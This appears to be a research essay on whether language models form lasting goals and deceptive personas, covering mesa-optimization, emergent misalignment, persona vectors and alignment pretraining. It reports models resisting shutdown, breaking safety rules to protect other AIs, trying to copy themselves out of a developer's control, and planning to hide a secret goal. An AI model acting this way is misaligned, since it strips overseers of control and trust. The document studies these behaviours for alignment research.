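Suppose the sequence begins 8, 4, 2. If Φ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step of gradient descent raises it by 0.01 × (8 × 4 + 4 × 2), to 0.4. Two more steps bring it to 0.48 and 0.496, close to the correct value of 0.5. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can perform such a step if each position holds both the current item and the previous one. In trained networks, probes recovered the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so the networks had learnt to store both items at each position. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) describes how a transformer that writes out its estimates can also take successive steps.

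*When Context Sticks* (2026) lists several alternatives to gradient descent as an explanation of how models learn from examples in their context. These include Bayesian inference and attention heads that find an earlier pattern and copy what followed it.

Even if the explanation is right, a least-squares solver is very different from a system with goals in the world. Its options are values of Φ, and it scores them by how well they fit numbers already in its input. It doesn't represent future events that it could bring about, or prefer some of them to others. Its objective stays the same from one sequence to the next, as a lasting goal would, but it is almost the same as the training loss, so optimizing it just makes the predictions better.

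Whether the solver searches at all is also debatable. The proof builds the update rule into the layer's weights, so the layer never compares candidates or calculates their scores. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a layer that finds the best Φ with a direct formula, and *MesaNet* (2025) builds such layers into language models. The designers supplied that solver, whereas a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense arises through training.

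### What reinforcement changes

After a language model has learnt to predict text, developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement. Suppose they let the maze predictor choose the steps and reward it for reaching A. Its output would then be its own choice of step rather than a forecast of another agent's. Planning better would earn it more reward than copying an agent's wrong turns.

The goal can change as well. During prediction, the network had to infer from the agent's past steps whether to search for A or B. In its new training, A is always the rewarded goal, so the network could ignore those steps and search for A every time. A would then be a lasting goal of the network, not one it inferred from the agent's history. Or the network might keep inferring the goal and learn only that histories like those in its new training indicate A. Both networks would earn the same reward.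 To tell them apart, researchers could give them the history of an agent clearly heading for B.

Bengio and colleagues are particularly concerned about rewards based on human approval, because such rewards select outputs for their effect on the people judging them. But a network could learn to win approval without any internal search, so not every behavior that reinforcement produces reflects a mesa-objective.

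### Goals that outlast their training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether goals persist when later training rewards something else. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every episode. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage, usually with a different object as the goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

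The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determined how often the agent would choose one over the other. For example, if object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73 percent of the time. Scores were fitted to three-quarters of the pairs. For 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

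After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even those the second goal didn't share. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents came to value it more strongly and valued the new shape less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

This is good evidence that early goals can survive later training, but the scores measure only behaviour. An agent that heads for anything shaped like a cross could have consistent preferences without searching for routes or representing an objective. The agents had also never learnt to predict anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether goals that a language model picks up from human text would persist too.

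The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted being shut down when they still had objectives to complete. Reinforcement could have taught the models to finish tasks in any context, or they could have been continuing the sort of story in which a machine refuses to be switched off. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, since doing so doesn't seem to serve any goal a user has given them. Researchers could test these explanations by giving a model the same unfinished tasks before and after reinforcement, in contexts that imply different attitudes to being shut down. If the model is continuing a story, its resistance should change with the context, whereas a model with a lasting goal should resist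 even when the context gives no reason to expect it.

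## Deceptive characters inside language models

A predictor can output a lie without having any goal that the lie serves. Suppose Sally has hidden her marble in the drawer, and Anne asks where it is. Sally wants to keep the marble, so she won't say "the drawer". Anne has just searched the basket, so "the basket" wouldn't fool her. The most likely answer is "the box", and log loss rewards a predictor for giving it high probability even though it is false. To work this out from the situation, the predictor has to track where the marble is, what Anne knows, and what Sally wants Anne to believe.

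If Sally cheated at cards three pages earlier in a story, an ideal predictor gives more weight to dishonest answers from her, even if the story never calls her a liar. Predicting other lies takes much less modelling. "The cheque is in the post" is such a common excuse that a predictor could complete it from surface statistics. A lie in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a liar's beliefs and plans.

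### Invention, error and lies

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model has no literal beliefs or intentions, but can play characters that have them. On this account, a model can produce three kinds of falsehood. It may make something up. It may play an honest character but have the wrong information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. Or it may play a character who deceives on purpose.

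Asking a model the same question many times helps to distinguish invented answers, honest errors and lies. Invented answers should vary widely, while an honest error should stay much the same. A lie may stay the same too, but a good liar adapts to the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so someone who poses as each customer in turn can expose the deception.

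They did not run this test. To pass it, a model would have to use what each customer knows. That would suggest the third level of modelling, but a simple rule such as "exaggerate whatever the customer hasn't mentioned" might also pass. The test would not detect a lie that the dealer tells every customer.

A model may also play a character who is hiding something without having settled what it is. If a user asks a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, then gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time. Each object fits the model's earlier replies, but the model never chose one. A model that writes private notes could avoid this by recording its choice.

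A language model can deceive without playing a character who lies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system as a whole would be withholding information it has.

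### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

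One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the character it is playing. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent probability that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time and an honest one 1 percent of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the probability would stay at 1 percent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation. Nadaf describes a rival explanation, in which the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

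In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. The written reasoning sometimes described that model as having a "bad boy" persona.

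To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they broke its activations down into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. They then added or subtracted the most promising ones. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature could also give an early warning, since it was already more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, though the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

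The effect was easy to reverse. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search for persona features to four open models. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

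Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

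This is strong evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have prevented it from portraying any reckless adviser. The code experiment also gave a different result from the one Betley's team found. In Nadaf's models, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent for the educational version. The educational control, which best supports the explanation based on character, may therefore not work on every model.

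All these studies show trait directions, which belong to the second of the four levels. A direction that makes answers more villainous could work without any record of what the villain believes or what the victims know. None of the studies tested for a planner that compares possible lies.

### Traits, roles and the assistant

Anthropic researchers found directions, which they call persona vectors, for ordinary traits too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain description of a trait, and then takes a difference between average activations, as Karvonen did for chess skill. Marks and colleagues report that these vectors control traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and that prompts and fine-tuning shift a model along the same directions. Again, this is evidence that the model uses traits, not that it tracks a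 set of goals.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' usual assistant, which lay near one end of this scale. Moving a model's activations away from that end made it more likely to stop identifying itself as an AI and take on a role completely.

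The researchers found nearly the same pattern when they ran one model's answers through the version that had only learnt to predict text. Fine-tuning therefore seems to select from distinctions the model had already learnt. The selection is fairly loose, since conversations about a user's distress or the model's own nature moved the models away from the assistant character, sometimes with harmful results.

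Marks and colleagues build on findings like these in a general account they call the persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are mostly talking to that character. They also say that the model must represent the Assistant's beliefs and goals, which would be the third level, but much of the internal evidence concerns traits.

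### Whether role play changes what a model encodes as true

When a language model plays a character who says false things, the model's own record of the facts may or may not change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* A model playing Charles Darwin, for instance, should say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled the results so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model make a false claim, challenged it, and recorded how often it defended the claim.

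| How they changed Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Defended them when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the last one uses different statements and its truth score is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities. But emergent misalignment still had a larger effect when the researchers used the same number of examples for both kinds of training. They caution that the probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

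In ordinary role play, the model apparently still represents the facts accurately when its character contradicts them. A truth probe therefore can't separate liars from sincere characters with outdated beliefs, because both say things that the model encodes as false. To identify a lie, researchers also need to know what the character believes. Some models encode characters' beliefs separately from reality in short stories. Sturgeon and colleagues found that false claims the character would have accepted scored higher than similar claims the character would have rejected. This suggests that the model represents something about the character's beliefs, but they didn't test whether it uses those beliefs to plan what to say.

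### When the likely author is an AI

A predictor may also infer that an AI wrote the text it is continuing. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare this to reading the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players of such a game were probably people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. A model prompted to continue a brilliant solution to a hard problem may likewise infer that only an advanced AI could have written it. If the model predicts that such an AI would probably be malicious, it may write what a malicious AI would write, including advice meant to manipulate the reader.

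Suppose a predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malicious superintelligence already exists, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would produce the solution themselves. If the superintelligence would certainly publish such a text, the probability that it wrote the text is about 91 percent. Asking for something people are even less likely to produce raises that probability. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the superintelligence would certainly publish the text. If it would do so only 1 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 9 percent.

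A predictor can imitate a malicious superintelligence if it represents the possibility of one and predicts what it would write, even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and has never seen text by a malicious AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. This helps only if the predictor assigns a higher probability to the disaster than to a superintelligence having faked the reports of it.

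No experiment has tested the full argument, but models sometimes continue the misbehaviour they find in their context. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue trying to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun. Anthropic interpreted this as the model deferring too much to its own earlier actions.

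Models also borrow from stories about AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, wrote a plan to hide it, and then gave an ordinary helpful answer. Its training probably never rewarded making paperclips. The deliberation took place in the text, so it doesn't show that a planner was running inside the network.

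### Changing how the training data describe AI

If models learn from such stories how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Early evidence came from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which estimated which training texts most affected a model's answers. When an early Anthropic assistant played a misaligned AI in two test conversations, the most influential texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

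Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learnt from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learnt from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

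| Training text | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AIs had a large effect, even in situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad AIs do harm is weaker. The model with added stories of bad AIs may have had almost no preference, since guessing would give 50 percent. Those stories also made no difference in situations the documents didn't cover.

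All four models then received the same further training in how to be an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training included text about good AIs. The model with added stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, but some models given those stories only late in training remained worse.

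These results show that descriptions of AI can change what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, but not that the model tracks the assistant's goals. It could answer many of the questions by following a rule such as "pick the option that defers to people". The models were also small, and the researchers trained each version only once. The stories of good AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment.

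*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models that had learnt to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. This fits the idea that models treat their own training as evidence about their character.

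### How consistent a character should be

If the assistant is one character among many, its traits should be fairly stable when the context clearly calls for the assistant, and change when the context suggests a different character. Outside a chat, Claude Opus 4.6 often behaves like a model that has only learnt to predict text. When Marks and colleagues asked it for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's file and continued the file.

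A rival view is that training turns the assistant's traits into the system's own stable disposition. If so, the same preferences should appear whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, the model must help poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability before its assistant training.

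The assistant's preferences can affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This is evidence against the view that the trained system is still a pure predictor, but it doesn't show that the system has a lasting objective. The preferences may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learnt to expect stories in which the assistant gets what it prefers.

On a third view, "character" is only a loose summary of many separate statistical habits. If so, behaviour should be patchy and sensitive to small changes in wording. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. In Nadaf's main experiment, the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. MacDiarmid's team found that ordinary safety training made their models behave well in chats, but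 not when the models carried out tasks on their own.

Separate habits don't easily explain why adding one feature changes answers on so many unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models also describe themselves differently from the original models, and that the two descriptions generally conflict, which fits a change of character. But a character can be more or less well defined. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on broad or narrow safety tasks, with answers that followed a particular ethical outlook. The models took on the expected outlooks, but some outlooks carried over to other questions better than others. Patchy behaviour is therefore compatible with both the first view and the third. If the model is choosing among characters, its behaviour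 should change with what the context implies about the speaker, even when the wording is unfamiliar. If it has only separate habits, its behaviour should depend mostly on how closely the wording resembles its training examples.
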